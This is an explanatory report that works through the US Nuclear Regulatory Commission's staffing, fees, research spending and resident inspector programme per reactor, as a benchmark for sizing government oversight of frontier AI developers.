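# Nuclear Regulatory Commission staffing per reactor as a benchmark for AI oversight

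## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the comparison with AI oversight

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is the federal agency that licenses and inspects civilian nuclear reactors and materials. Its enacted budget for fiscal year 2026 paid for the equivalent of 2,802 full-time staff, according to its *Congressional Budget Justification Fiscal Year 2027*. The country has 95 operating power reactors, so the NRC has between 29 and 30 staff for each one. Some writers on AI policy have pointed to nuclear regulation as a template for overseeing the few companies that build the most capable AI models. The staffing ratio raises the question of what similar attention to those companies would look like.

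The meaning of the staff-per-reactor ratio depends on what the NRC's 2,800 staff do, since many of them never deal with a power reactor, and on what in an AI company corresponds to a reactor. The staff total is also changing, and the NRC requested 2,606 for fiscal year 2027.

### Origins

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The NRC's *Governing Legislation* explains that, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, the Atomic Energy Commission developed and produced the country's nuclear weapons. It also developed civilian uses of nuclear material and regulated their safety. During the 1960s, a growing number of critics charged that its rules were too weak on radiation protection, reactor safety, plant siting and the environment. According to the NRC's history, by 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power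 agreed that promotion and regulation belonged in different agencies.

President Gerald Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on 11 October 1974. According to Wellock and Boyle (2025), the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy, the Act split the Atomic Energy Commission in two. The NRC took over regulation, and a new Energy Research and Development Administration took over most of the other work. Both agencies opened on 19 January 1975, and the Energy Research and Development Administration became part of the Department of Energy in 1977. The NRC was also given a research function so that it could check safety questions for itself. Its remit excluded defence nuclear facilities, which it still does not regulate.

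### What the NRC does

A commission of up to five members heads the NRC. The President nominates them and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. They set policy, issue orders and decide legal disputes. An Executive Director for Operations runs the staff, who work at headquarters in Rockville, Maryland, in four regional offices and at the plants, where the NRC posts resident inspectors.

Much of the staff's work begins with rules. The Atomic Energy Act gives the NRC very wide discretion to set and enforce whatever standards it "may deem necessary or desirable in order to protect health and safety". The NRC's regulations and guidance cover how companies must design, build, run and guard their plants. One rule requires every plant to be able to defeat a set of hypothetical attackers, called the design-basis threat, which the NRC keeps checking against real intelligence.

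Nobody may run a civilian power reactor without an NRC licence, and the people at the controls need licences of their own. A company must apply again to change the terms of its licence or to keep running a reactor after the licence expires, and NRC engineers review the application.

The NRC inspects nuclear plants to find out whether they comply with their licences. Under the Reactor Oversight Process, which it has used since 2000, it judges each plant by what its inspectors find and by performance figures that the company reports. It can take enforcement action when it finds a violation. The NRC also keeps an emergency organisation for accidents and security incidents, and studies events at plants in the United States and abroad to see whether the same fault could occur elsewhere.

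The NRC's research office is less well known than its inspectors, but it is important to any comparison with AI because it gives the agency its own technical evidence, so the agency does not have to rely on what the companies tell it. In fiscal year 2026, some of the office's funding went to work on steam generator integrity, the cracking of metal under stress in reactor water, cybersecurity, and computer codes that model how heat and neutrons behave in a reactor core.

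Congress and the White House have recently pushed the NRC to change. In response to the ADVANCE Act of 2024, a law meant to speed up the licensing of new reactors, the commission adopted a mission statement that includes "enabling" nuclear energy as well as protecting the public. In May 2025 President Trump ordered a wholesale revision of the NRC's regulations. A reorganisation on 15 June 2026 grouped the agency's work under new reactors, operating reactors, and materials and waste. The NRC's staffing in 2026 is therefore partly the result of an ongoing political argument about how much regulation the industry needs.

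### Duties beyond power reactors

The NRC regulates much besides power reactors. It licenses radioactive materials for hospitals, universities and industry, including the sources that radiographers use to look for flaws in welds. It oversees 29 research reactors, test reactors and similar facilities, and the plants that convert and enrich uranium and make it into fuel. It also regulates spent fuel, radioactive waste, the transport of nuclear material, the dismantling of closed plants, and imports and exports. In the enacted 2026 budget, materials and waste account for 463 of the agency's 2,802 staff, not counting any share of the lawyers, computer specialists and managers who support the whole agency.

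A state can sign an agreement with the NRC to take over regulation of certain materials users within its borders, once it has shown that its programme is adequate and compatible with the NRC's. The NRC keeps authority over nuclear power plants in every state. The federal total of 2,802 excludes state inspectors, so it understates the number of people in the country who regulate nuclear material. It also overstates the number who work on reactors, because it includes NRC staff who do other work.

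### What the figures count

A full-time equivalent (FTE) is one person working full time for a year. Two people who work half time all year count as one FTE, as do two people who each work full time for six months. Agencies budget for staff in FTEs, so the staffing figure in a budget can differ from the number of people an agency employs.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* for April to June 2026 projected that the agency would use 2,452.6 full-time equivalents by the end of the fiscal year, about 350 fewer than Congress had funded. *Nuclear Power*, a September 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the NRC's net loss at about 500 staff between July 2024 and June 2026, most of them through voluntary retirement. The familiar figure of 2,800 is therefore the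 staffing Congress funded, and the lower number is also needed to judge how much attention a reactor actually gets.

An FTE provides less than a full year of regulatory work. To calculate its fees, the NRC assumes that an employee who works directly on its programmes spends 1,481 hours a year on that work. Leave, holidays, training and general administration take up the rest of the working year.

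A staff ratio is regulator staff divided by the number of things regulated, so it also depends on whether those things are reactors, sites or operating companies. A reactor is one power-producing unit, a site is one plant location with all its reactors, and an operating company is the firm that holds the licence to run them. Nuclear News' *Power & Operations* (2026) reported that in June 2026 the NRC renewed the licences of Hatch-1 and Hatch-2, which Southern Nuclear runs at the Hatch plant in Baxley, Georgia. Hatch counts as two reactors, one site and one operating company, so the same number of regulators gives a ratio twice as high per site as per reactor there.

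The number of reactors changes from year to year. The NRC counted 94 when it set its fees for fiscal year 2025 and 95 for fiscal year 2026, because the closed Palisades plant in Michigan returned to operating status. Two more closed plants, Crane and Duane Arnold, may also return. If companies build small modular reactors, they will complicate the count, since the NRC's fee rules allow several small units to count as one "bundled unit".

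### Who pays for the regulators

The companies that the NRC regulates provide most of its funding. The Nuclear Energy Innovation and Modernization Act requires the agency to recover approximately its whole budget from fees, except for certain activities that taxpayers fund. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026), the final fee rule in the Federal Register of 16 June 2026, lists an enacted budget of $971.5 million. The excluded activities, which include international work, support for state programmes and preparation for advanced reactor designs, came to $152.6 million. After small billing adjustments, licensees and applicants must pay the remaining $818.8 million.

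They pay it in two ways. About $188.2 million comes from charges for particular services, such as reviewing an application or inspecting a plant, and the NRC bills most of these by the hour. The hourly rate in the 2026 rule is $337. To reach it, the NRC adds the pay of its direct programme staff ($361.3 million) to the cost of programme support ($115.3 million) and of agency overheads ($312.3 million). It then divides the total by the hours that the direct staff work:

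$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 FTE × 1,481 hours) ≈ $337 an hour

More than half of that rate pays for people and services supporting the engineer whose time appears on the invoice. Under the formula, the hourly rate rises when direct staff leave and overheads stay much the same. This is the main reason the rate rose from $318 the year before, as the NRC budgeted for about 121 fewer direct staff. Developers of advanced reactors pay a reduced rate of $154 because Congress removed the overheads from it.

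Annual fees bring in the remaining $630.6 million, most of it from power reactors. The NRC allocated $682.4 million of its budget to the operating power reactor class, subtracted the $158.6 million it expected to collect in service charges, and made some small adjustments for waste, transport and billing. It then divided the remaining $527.6 million equally among the 95 reactors, which gives an annual fee of $5,554,000 per reactor. Operators also pay $325,000 per reactor towards the regulation of spent fuel storage and decommissioning, which brings the combined annual fee to $5,879,000. Southern Nuclear owes a little under $11.8 million a year for its two reactors at Hatch, in addition to the NRC's hourly charges.

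That fee is the same for every reactor, regardless of its age or how well it is run, although a troubled plant will need more hours of inspection. For fuel plants, the NRC bases the fee on how much regulatory effort each kind of plant's processes require, both for safety and for safeguards against the theft or diversion of nuclear material. A plant that handles highly enriched uranium, which can be used in weapons, pays $5,827,000 a year, while one that makes ordinary low-enriched fuel pays $1,975,000. An industrial radiographer pays $34,300. The NRC has long used both flat fees and fees based on hazard, and a regulator of AI companies could use either method.

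Fee funding spares taxpayers the expense, but Congress still sets the NRC's budget each year, which limits how many people it can hire. Congress has also said that, as far as practicable, the annual fee for an operating reactor should not exceed its 2015 level, adjusted for inflation. For fiscal year 2026 that ceiling was $6,537,000, and the actual fee was $983,000 lower.

### Frontier AI developers and the nuclear comparison

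A frontier AI developer is a company, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, that trains AI models at or near the highest level of capability. The term already appears in American law, in California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) examines the choices the state faces in implementing that act. Because the highest level of capability keeps changing, no agency can count frontier developers the way the NRC counts reactors. Wills, in *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers*, suggests setting a threshold based on computing power or another technical measure. A company would have to submit to government supervision before training a model above it. A frontier developer under this definition is a firm, so it is more like the operator Southern Nuclear than the reactor Hatch-1, which makes a per-reactor staffing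 ratio hard to apply directly.

Wills lists nuclear power with aviation, food and drugs, and environmental protection as fields where officials already supervise private companies that know more than the government does, and argues that the same approach could suit AI. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI*, a policy proposal that circulated in November 2026, borrows more directly from nuclear oversight. Its plan for independent examiners inside AI companies follows federal oversight of large financial institutions and nuclear power plants. Its scale of AI hazard levels, with stronger safeguards at each step, follows how the Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities and how health officials grade laboratories that handle dangerous germs. These comparisons don't settle how many examiners the government would need, but the NRC's staffing figures might help.

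The NRC's number of staff per reactor has some practical interest now, because Congress has begun to consider what a federal AI regulator would look like. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals from members of Congress, each of which would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models. One of them, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, would require approval before a company could release an advanced model, which is fairly close to how the NRC licenses reactors. The Commerce Department also promotes American business, and Congress decided in 1974 that it no longer wanted the same agency to promote and regulate nuclear power.

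## How many staff and how much research money there are per reactor

The usual figure of 29 or 30 staff per reactor counts everyone at the NRC. The agency budgets by programme and then by type of work, so a reader can also calculate the ratio for smaller groups of staff. It drops from 29.5 for the whole agency to about 3 for the staff who inspect plants.

The table below comes from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's budget justification for fiscal year 2027, which lists the staffing that Congress enacted for 2026 and that the agency requested for 2027. The ratios per reactor use 95 reactors. The ratios per site use 55 sites, calculated from the NRC's figures for total inspection hours and hours per site.

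| Staff counted | FTE, 2026 enacted | Per reactor | Per site | FTE, 2027 requested | Per reactor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole agency | 2,802 | 29.5 | 50.9 | 2,606 | 27.4 |
| Operating Reactors programme with its share of central support staff | 1,747 | 18.4 | 31.8 | 1,622 | 17.1 |
| Operating Reactors programme alone | 1,380 | 14.5 | 25.1 | 1,276 | 13.4 |
| Oversight work within that programme | 485 | 5.1 | 8.8 | 445 | 4.7 |
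| Direct inspection of power reactors | not listed | – | – | 280 | 2.9 |

For most purposes, the best figure is 18.4 staff per reactor. It covers all the NRC's work on reactors already licensed to operate, plus a share of the agency's support staff. The least suitable of the five figures is 29.5, because over a third of the staff it counts work on something other than those 95 reactors.

### What each step removes

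The New Reactors programme has 317 FTE in the enacted 2026 budget. Its staff review designs, sites and construction plans for reactors that are not yet running, so the whole-agency ratio includes these staff but not the reactors they work on. Materials and waste account for another 463 FTE, and the Office of the Inspector General, which audits and investigates the NRC itself, has 68. With the support staff for the new reactor and materials programmes, these groups total 1,055 FTE. Excluding them lowers the ratio from 29.5 to 18.4 FTE per operating reactor.

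Of the 1,747 remaining FTE, 367 are central support staff. Without them, the Operating Reactors programme has 1,380 FTE, or 14.5 per reactor. This figure includes staff for the 29 research reactors and similar facilities, but they add only about 0.3 FTE per power reactor, based on the 30 FTE the NRC assigned to them in its 2027 request.

Oversight is the largest type of work in the programme, and its 485 FTE come to 5.1 per reactor. This ratio measures how closely the NRC watches plants, but it leaves out 325 FTE in licensing, 314 in supervision and mission support, 99 in research, 51 in event response, 46 in training and 30 in rule writing, along with a few smaller groups. Existing plants need much of this work. An operating company must get the NRC's permission before it changes many of the terms on which it runs a plant, and the NRC forecast 562 licence amendments and exemptions for 2026,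 nearly six per reactor.

The narrowest count is the 280 FTE that the NRC's 2027 request sets aside to inspect power reactors and check that they comply with its rules and their licences. The NRC does not list a matching figure for 2026, so the fair comparison is with the 445 FTE in its 2027 request for oversight. This final step lowers the count from 4.7 staff per reactor to 2.9. The NRC separately lists 89 FTE for cybersecurity, emergency preparedness, its headquarters operations centre and the mock attacks that test a plant's guards, although some of those people probably belong under event response.

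Records of hours worked offer a check on the inspection figure. NRC staff spent 279,469 hours on inspection and related work at operating power reactor sites in calendar year 2025, or 5,081 hours per site, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's status report for April to June 2026. At the 1,481 hours a year that the fee formula assumes for a direct employee, the total equals about 189 FTE, or 2.0 per reactor. A government shutdown that began on 1 October 2025 prevented the NRC from completing some of that year's inspections, so the figure is a little low. The staffing plan and the hours record measure slightly different things, but together they put direct inspection at two to three full-time people per reactor.

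### How to share out the support staff

The NRC's enacted 2026 budget includes 574 FTE for corporate support. They include 166 in information technology, 91 in finance, 73 in administrative services and 46 in human resources. Another 128 work in policy support, which covers the commissioners' offices, legal advice and relations with Congress. None of them is assigned to a particular reactor. Leaving them all out would understate the regulator's size, because inspectors rely on them for hiring and computer support. Counting all 574 toward operating reactors would inflate the staff per reactor, because they also support the staff who license hospitals.

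In an appendix on the full cost of its programmes, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allots 367 of the 574 to operating reactors, 84 to new reactors and 123 to materials and waste. The numbers fit a simple rule. Every programme receives about 0.27 support FTE for each FTE of its own, so the calculation for operating reactors is:

1,380 × (574 ÷ 2,161) ≈ 367

Here 2,161 is the combined staff of all the reactor, materials and waste programmes. The allotment is therefore a bookkeeping calculation and does not record how the lawyers or accountants spent their time. One contested reactor licence could easily require more legal work than many hospital licences.

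The fee system divides the budget differently and gives a somewhat higher figure. The Operating Reactors programme costs $609.0 million in 2026 at full cost, or $6.4 million per reactor. In its fee rule, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission allocated $682.4 million to the operating power reactor class, or $7.2 million per reactor. The fee class is wider, partly because it includes some applications to build new plants. Both methods are reasonable, and the difference of about 12 percent between them is a fair indication of how precise any of these ratios can be.

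The table's oversight and inspection rows leave out the managers and support staff that inspectors need. Dividing the programme's supervisors and mission support staff among its other types of work in proportion to the size of each, and then adding central support by the NRC's own rule, raises the 485 oversight FTE to about 795, or 8.4 per reactor. The same calculation raises the 280 inspection FTE in the 2027 request to about 457, or 4.8 per reactor. It assumes that inspectors need as much management and support as everyone else, which may not be true. Still, anyone who wants to copy the NRC's inspection effort should start from something like 4.8 staff per facility rather than 2.9 inspectors alone, because inspectors need other staff to pay them, train them and act on what they find.

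### People the count leaves out

The NRC gets some of its expertise from contractors, who are not included in a count of federal staff. The budget allows a rough upper limit on their number. The pay figures in the fee rule come to about $228,000 per direct employee, so the 1,380 FTE in the Operating Reactors programme cost around $315 million. Subtracting that and $12.9 million for travel from the programme's $411.6 million leaves a little over $80 million for contractors, software, equipment and other purchases. If all of it went to contractors at NRC pay rates, it would support about 365 people, or nearly four per reactor. The true number must be lower, since part of the money buys computer systems.

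Contractors appear to help even with inspections. In April 2026 the commission told its staff to assess whether the NRC could bring its cybersecurity inspection capability in-house by 2029.

The Department of Energy's national laboratories have long helped the NRC. In fiscal year 1982, the NRC's materials and safeguards office alone completed 152 procurement actions with them, according to the NRC's *Budget Estimates Fiscal Year 1984/85* (1983). The agency also planned to use inspection and evaluation reports by the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry set up to check its own plants. The institute's evaluators examine the same reactors as the NRC, but staff ratios for the NRC have never included them because they do not work for the government.

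Leaving out inspectors who work for state programmes affects only the whole-agency figure, because states do not regulate power plants. The enacted 2026 budget does include 42 FTE who oversee the state programmes or give them regulatory support.

Others also pay for a small amount of the NRC's work. The NRC expected this work to take 16.7 FTE in 2026, including nine employees on loan to the Department of Energy to help speed up advanced reactors. Foreign partners were due to contribute $2.3 million to joint research. These amounts are too small to change any ratio in the table.

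### Enacted, requested and actual staff

A budget contains several kinds of staffing figures, which writers often confuse. The requested figure is the staffing the agency asked for. The enacted figure is the staffing Congress funded, which may differ from the request. The actual figure is the staffing the agency used, which depends on how many people it could hire and keep.

| Fiscal year and type of figure | Whole agency, FTE | Per reactor (95) | Operating Reactors, FTE | Oversight, FTE | Budget, $ million |
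|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 enacted | 2,921 | 30.7 | 1,498 | 510 | 944.1 |
| 2025 actual | 2,809 | 29.6 | 1,453 | 489 | 983.3 |
| 2026 enacted | 2,802 | 29.5 | 1,380 | 485 | 971.5 |
| 2026 projected use | 2,453 | 25.8 | not listed | not listed | not listed |
| 2027 requested | 2,606 | 27.4 | 1,276 | 445 | 892.3 |

In 2025 the NRC used 112 fewer full-time equivalents (FTE) than Congress had funded. The gap for 2026 is about three times as large, mainly because 357 people left in the first nine months of the fiscal year and only 72 joined. That left the NRC with about 26 staff per reactor in 2026.

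The 2027 request is for 2,606 FTE, which is 196 (7 percent) fewer than in the enacted 2026 budget. But it is also about 150 more than the NRC projected it would use in 2026, so if Congress grants the request in full, the agency will have to hire more people than it loses to reach that level.

The shortage's effect on reactor work is harder to estimate because the Nuclear Regulatory Commission projects staff use by office, not by programme, and its reorganisation in June moved many people between offices partway through the year. If the percentage shortfall were the same everywhere, the full-cost ratio for operating reactors would fall from 18.4 to about 16.1, and the oversight ratio from 5.1 to about 4.5. But the shortfall seems to be uneven. The research office, which remained separate, was on course to use 161.5 of its 177.3 budgeted FTE, a shortfall of 9 percent, compared with 12 percent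 for the agency as a whole.

Money is a poor guide to staffing at the NRC. In 2025 the agency used fewer staff than Congress had funded but committed $39 million more than the enacted budget. Most of its appropriation remains available until spent, so it can carry money into later years. In June 2026 it had $1,000.9 million available, including carryover, which was about $29 million more than the enacted amount.

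### How many reactors are operating

The reactor count in the ratio also needs checking. The NRC's four regions had 20, 35, 22 and 18 reactors in 2026, for a total of 95. That total includes Palisades, an 805-megawatt reactor that its previous owner shut down in May 2022. The NRC has counted it as operating since 25 August 2025, but it has not produced any electricity since the shutdown.

Workers began loading fuel at Palisades at the end of August 2026 and stopped in September after a fuel assembly tilted over inside the reactor. Holtec, the owner, had a special machine built to retrieve it. All 204 assemblies are now in place. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reported on 30 November that the plant had reached cold shutdown, meaning its cooling water is at atmospheric pressure and below 93°C. Holtec still has to test the plant's safety systems,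 bring it up to normal temperature and pressure, start a chain reaction and connect it to the grid.

So 94 of the 95 reactors were in service at the end of November. Using 94 would raise the whole-agency ratio from 29.5 to 29.8, a much smaller change than any that comes from changing which staff are counted. There is still a good case for using 95, because Palisades needs regulators whether or not it is selling power. Overseeing the restart of a closed plant may even take more of their time than overseeing an ordinary one, and the NRC estimated the cost of the restart's safety and environmental review at $5.9 million.

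### Research money per reactor

The enacted 2026 budget contains $42.6 million and 99 FTE for research on operating reactors, and $19.1 million and 57 FTE for research on new ones. The total is $61.7 million and 156 FTE, about 6 percent of the NRC's budget. Dividing that by 95 reactors gives $650,000 and 1.6 researchers per reactor, but this again wrongly counts staff whose reactors do not exist yet. Counting only research on operating reactors gives about $449,000 and one researcher per reactor.

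| Fiscal year and type of figure | Research, $ million | Share of NRC budget | Research FTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1982 actual | 220.3 | 47% | 276 |
| 2025 enacted | 60.5 | 6.4% | 185 |
| 2025 actual | 65.4 | 6.7% | 163 |
| 2026 enacted | 61.7 | 6.4% | 156 |
| 2027 requested | 50.7 | 5.7% | 134 |

The figures for 2025 onwards cover only research on operating and new reactors, while the 1982 figures cover the whole research programme, including $12.2 million of outside work on nuclear waste.

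The NRC divides its research into confirmatory and anticipatory work. Confirmatory research, termed "confirmatory assessment" in the 1974 law, means independently checking companies' safety claims.

For example, the NRC expects an application in fiscal year 2027 to raise the power of both reactors at the Hatch plant. A reactor running at higher power produces more heat, which the cooling system must still be able to remove if a pipe breaks. Southern Nuclear will submit calculations to show that the system can do this. The NRC's researchers develop and maintain separate computer codes for the flow of heat and water, so the agency's engineers can simulate the same accident and check whether they get the same result. Without those codes, they could check the company's reasoning for mistakes but would have no independent result to compare with the company's.

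Anticipatory research prepares the NRC for questions it expects to face later. The agency's 2027 budget request includes work on methods and tools for assessing floating nuclear plants moored in port, which raise problems that the existing fleet does not. If the NRC waited for an application before studying these problems, it would either delay the applicant or make a decision it was not equipped to make. Other anticipatory research covers microreactors and the security of factories that would build reactors for delivery elsewhere.

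The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2027 budget request would cut research funding by 18 percent and research staff by 14 percent, while the agency's whole budget would shrink by 8 percent. The agency attributes the cut for operating reactors to a focus on high-priority work. For new reactors, it cites an instruction from the commission to narrow the scope of research and a need to move resources from preparation to licensing as companies file more applications. Projects that would lose money include some on microreactors, fusion, cybersecurity and ways to isolate reactors from earthquakes. Research done ahead of applications is easy to postpone because no applicant is waiting for it, but the delay may cause problems later, when the agency has to review a design it has not studied.

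There are already signs of a slowdown. The NRC reports research projects that take more than two FTE or $650,000 in outside support over their lifetime, and its research office neither started nor completed any of that size between April and June 2026. Research can take years, so a single quarter may not mean much.

### Research spending around 1980

In fiscal year 1982, three years after the accident at Three Mile Island, the NRC spent $220.3 million of its $466.5 million budget, nearly half, on research. The 2026 figure for research is 72 percent lower before adjusting for inflation and over 90 percent lower after, because consumer prices have more than tripled since 1982. The two sets of figures differ in what they cover, but this accounts for only a small part of the fall.

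The staff numbers changed much less, so counting researchers would miss most of the decline in the agency's research. In 1982, 276 of the NRC's 3,468 FTE, or 8 percent, worked in research. The 2026 budget has 156, almost 6 percent of the total. The big change was in the money available to spend outside the agency. In 1982 the research office put $203.4 million, or 92 percent of its funds, into what the NRC called programme support, which paid for contracts and equipment. At the average pay implied by the fee rule, more than half of the 2026 research budget goes to the NRC's own staff.

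The NRC could spend a lot on research while using few of its own staff. In 1982 the Loss-of-Fluid Test (LOFT), an experimental reactor in Idaho where researchers deliberately staged accidents in which the core lost its cooling water, cost the agency $42.9 million and occupied three of its FTE. Even without adjusting for inflation, that is slightly more than the NRC's whole 2026 budget for research on operating reactors. The agency cut its funding for LOFT to $15 million in 1983 and requested none for 1984, when the facility was continuing as an international project.

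Much of the other work then also dealt with severe accidents. Researchers were studying small leaks of the kind that led to the Three Mile Island accident, human error in control rooms and maintenance, and the chance that an earthquake would cause a radiation release. They planned to pressurize concrete containment structures and compare the results with engineers' predictions. Some of this work did not need repeating, which may partly explain why a regulator with a mature technology can manage on a smaller share. The 1982 budget is probably more relevant to AI than the current one, because the NRC was still trying to find out how the reactors it had licensed could fail.

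## Resident inspectors at each plant

The NRC uses two to three full-time people per reactor for direct inspection. Some travel to plants from its regional offices, and the rest are resident inspectors, who work permanently at a plant. The NRC posts at least two resident inspectors at every site, so 55 sites need at least 110. That minimum is about 1.2 per reactor and only 4 percent of the staff that Congress funded for 2026. Resident inspectors are the closest thing in nuclear regulation to the government examiners that some people want to place inside AI companies.

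### What a resident inspector does

Residents spend much of their time observing the plant directly. According to the NRC, they visit the control room, read the operators' logbook, watch operators at work and walk through the plant to check its condition. They observe tests and repairs of important equipment, and ask workers whether they have any safety concerns. They also read the company's corrective action records, which list the problems its staff have found and what they have done about them. When something goes wrong, the residents make the NRC's first assessment of what happened.

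Resident inspectors have wide access to the plant. *Report to Congress on the Resident Inspector Program* (Greher, Thompson and Slider, 1980) explained that they move around without an escort, find documents without help and go straight to the person who can answer a question.

A plant is too big to inspect completely, so inspectors check a sample of it in the baseline inspection. The NRC's written procedure for each subject gives a range for how many samples they should take. For example, *Recommendations to Revise the Reactor Oversight Process Baseline Inspection Program* (King, 2026) proposed lowering the range for fire protection from 16–24 samples to 12–20. Inspectors choose the samples themselves, so a resident who keeps seeing rubbish in one pump room can check that room for fire hazards.

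When inspectors find that a company has fallen short, they first decide whether the problem is more than minor. The company has to correct a minor problem, but the NRC does not normally publish it as a finding. If the problem is more than minor, the NRC gives it a colour for its safety significance. Green means very low significance, white means low, and yellow and red mean higher levels. Most findings are green. A finding above green can lead to extra inspections.

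Residents are generalists, so specialists from the regional offices visit to inspect subjects such as radiation protection, security, fire protection, engineering design and emergency planning. As Travers (1999) explained in *N+1 Resident Inspector Staffing Policy*, residents need to know enough about these subjects to notice a possible problem, which the specialists can examine in depth.

In a survey that the NRC's inspector general published in 2014, only 52 percent of resident inspectors said they received timely, high-quality technical support on regulatory questions. One in five could not easily find the right person to ask at headquarters, according to *NRC's First-line Nuclear Defenders* (Lochbaum 2014).

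### Training and independence

Some residents come from the US Navy's nuclear programme or the nuclear industry, and others straight from university. Before they qualify, a board of at least three people examines how they would handle situations they are likely to meet at a plant. Every three years they take refresher training on the type of reactor they inspect.

American power reactors are either pressurized water reactors or boiling water reactors, and the NRC has not always matched its inspectors to the right type. Lochbaum taught the boiling water course at the NRC's training centre. One of his students had spent 30 years working on pressurized water reactors. Another, a recent graduate, did very well, but the NRC soon sent that inspector to a pressurized water plant. In the 2014 survey, 19 percent of resident inspectors said the NRC did not properly consider people's backgrounds when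 assigning them to sites.

Residents usually live near the plant and see its staff every day, so the NRC has rules to keep them independent. They can stay at one plant for at most seven years. They must tell their managers about any existing relationship with the plant's staff or contractors, and the NRC discourages them from joining social activities that involve plant employees. The NRC also posts at least two residents to each site, and Greher and colleagues thought that having a colleague on site was the best protection against an inspector growing too close to the company.

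Because of the seven-year limit, the NRC regularly has to replace inspectors who know a plant well. *Summary of Reactor Oversight Process Self-Assessment Activities in Calendar Year 2025* (Aird, 2026) reported that seven resident offices were less than 90 percent staffed in 2025. In an office with two posts, that is equivalent to one post being vacant for more than ten weeks.

### How the programme began

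In the early 1970s, inspectors worked from regional offices and spent only about a quarter of their time inspecting plants, so they had to rely heavily on the companies' records. In June 1974 the Atomic Energy Commission began a trial in which two inspectors moved close to the plants, each covering two sites. The NRC took over the trial and ended it in late 1976. It concluded that the inspectors had spent more time on site and knew the plants better, and it saw no clear evidence that they had lost their objectivity.

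*NRC Inspection Alternatives* (Volgenau, 1977) then compared five ways of organising inspections. Volgenau ran the NRC's inspection office, and his staff estimated what each option would require in fiscal year 1981.

| Where inspectors would work | Inspection office staff | Cost, $ million | Hours on site |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regional offices, as before | 925 | 43.1 | 175,000 |
| Near clusters of sites | 1,098 | 51.3 | 220,000 |
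| Full time at each site | 1,147 | 55.4 | 375,000 |
| At operating plants day and night | 1,410 | 66.9 | 825,000 |
| Also in the control room day and night | 1,784 | 80.5 | 1,320,000 |

Volgenau recommended full-time resident inspectors, who would cost about 30 percent more than the existing system but would more than double the hours on site and do eight times as much direct observation and measurement. Keeping inspectors there day and night would have more than doubled the hours again for another 21 percent, but Volgenau thought there was too little significant activity outside normal working hours to keep a highly qualified inspector busy. He turned down the two options that offered the most hours for the money because he cared more about what inspectors would do with the time.

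President Carter asked the NRC in April 1977 to station inspectors at nuclear plants, and the commissioners approved the plan that June. The NRC assigned 20 inspectors in 1978. By the end of September 1979 it had 40 on site, against a goal of 49. Greher and colleagues blamed the shortfall on administrative problems and the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979, which took up inspectors' time.

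The accident also led the NRC to expand the programme. In July 1979 the commissioners decided to post at least two residents at most sites. The NRC planned to have 157 residents by the end of fiscal year 1980, with 135 at operating plants, 20 at construction sites and two at fuel plants. By 1981 every operating site had residents, according to Lochbaum.

Filling the new posts so quickly used up the NRC's supply of experienced inspectors, and there was some concern that the regional offices would struggle to supervise plants and respond to incidents. Many inspectors also lost money when they moved, because the government did not cover the full cost.

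### How many inspectors each site gets

The 1979 plan gave two residents to a site with one or two reactors and three to a site with three. In 1988, worried about safety performance, the NRC adopted a more generous rule called "N+1", under which each site had one more resident than it had reactors. The NRC could do its basic inspections without the additional resident, but having one gave it more time to investigate problems particular to the plant, cover during holidays and training, and a person it could send to other sites.

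From 1992 the NRC made exceptions to the rule for plants with good safety ratings, but it had withdrawn seven of them by 1999. In September 1999 Travers, who then ran the NRC's staff, recommended dropping the rule at the 34 sites with more than one reactor. He pointed out that the average reactor had 0.49 automatic shutdowns in 1998, down from 5.28 in 1985. The rule also kept inspectors at plants that no longer needed them. When the NRC's budget for extra inspections shrank, its regional offices mostly cut their travelling inspectors, then had to borrow resident inspectors from good plants to help at worse ones.

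Travers proposed not refilling the extra posts as people left. The N+1 rule then fell out of use, and the NRC's minimum is now two residents per site.

| Reactors at the site | 1979 plan | 1988 rule | 1999 proposal | Minimum today |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Two | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Three | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

The change took a two-reactor site such as Hatch from 1.5 residents per reactor to a minimum of one. A single-reactor site has two residents. A three-reactor site with only the minimum would have 0.67 per reactor, although the NRC can post more. Nationwide, the 1988 rule would now require 150 residents (one for each of the 95 reactors and one more for each of the 55 sites), compared with the current minimum of 110.

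Travers considered having one resident at single-reactor sites but decided against it. With two, one can cover when the other is on holiday or in training, and each has someone knowledgeable to discuss problems with. These reasons apply equally to small and large plants, so the minimum of two has little to do with how much inspection a reactor needs.

### The 2026 cut in inspection hours

In March 2026 the commission approved the largest change to the Reactor Oversight Process since it began in 2000. King, who runs the NRC's staff, had proposed keeping two resident inspectors at every site but cutting baseline inspection hours by 38 percent, a figure for a site with two pressurized water reactors.

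| Subject of inspection | Hours a year before | Hours a year proposed | Hours cut |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactor safety | 1,145 | 797 | 348 |
| Emergency preparedness | 144 | 63 | 81 |
| Radiation protection | 115 | 71 | 44 |
| Security | 287 | 149 | 138 |
| Corrective action, event follow-up and performance figures | 327 | 165 | 162 |
| Total | 2,018 | 1,245 | 773 |

The 38 percent cut is 773 divided by a starting total of 2,018, though King elsewhere gives that total as 2,012. The starting total is an estimate from 1 January 2025, when the NRC expected inspectors to take a "nominal" number of samples, between the minimum and the maximum. The new total assumes that they take the minimum. The NRC switched to the minimum in July 2025, so part of the cut came before the commission's vote. The 38 percent also includes the cut in security inspection, which the commission approved separately on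 3 April 2026, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Realizing Efficiencies in the Reactor Security Inspection Program*.

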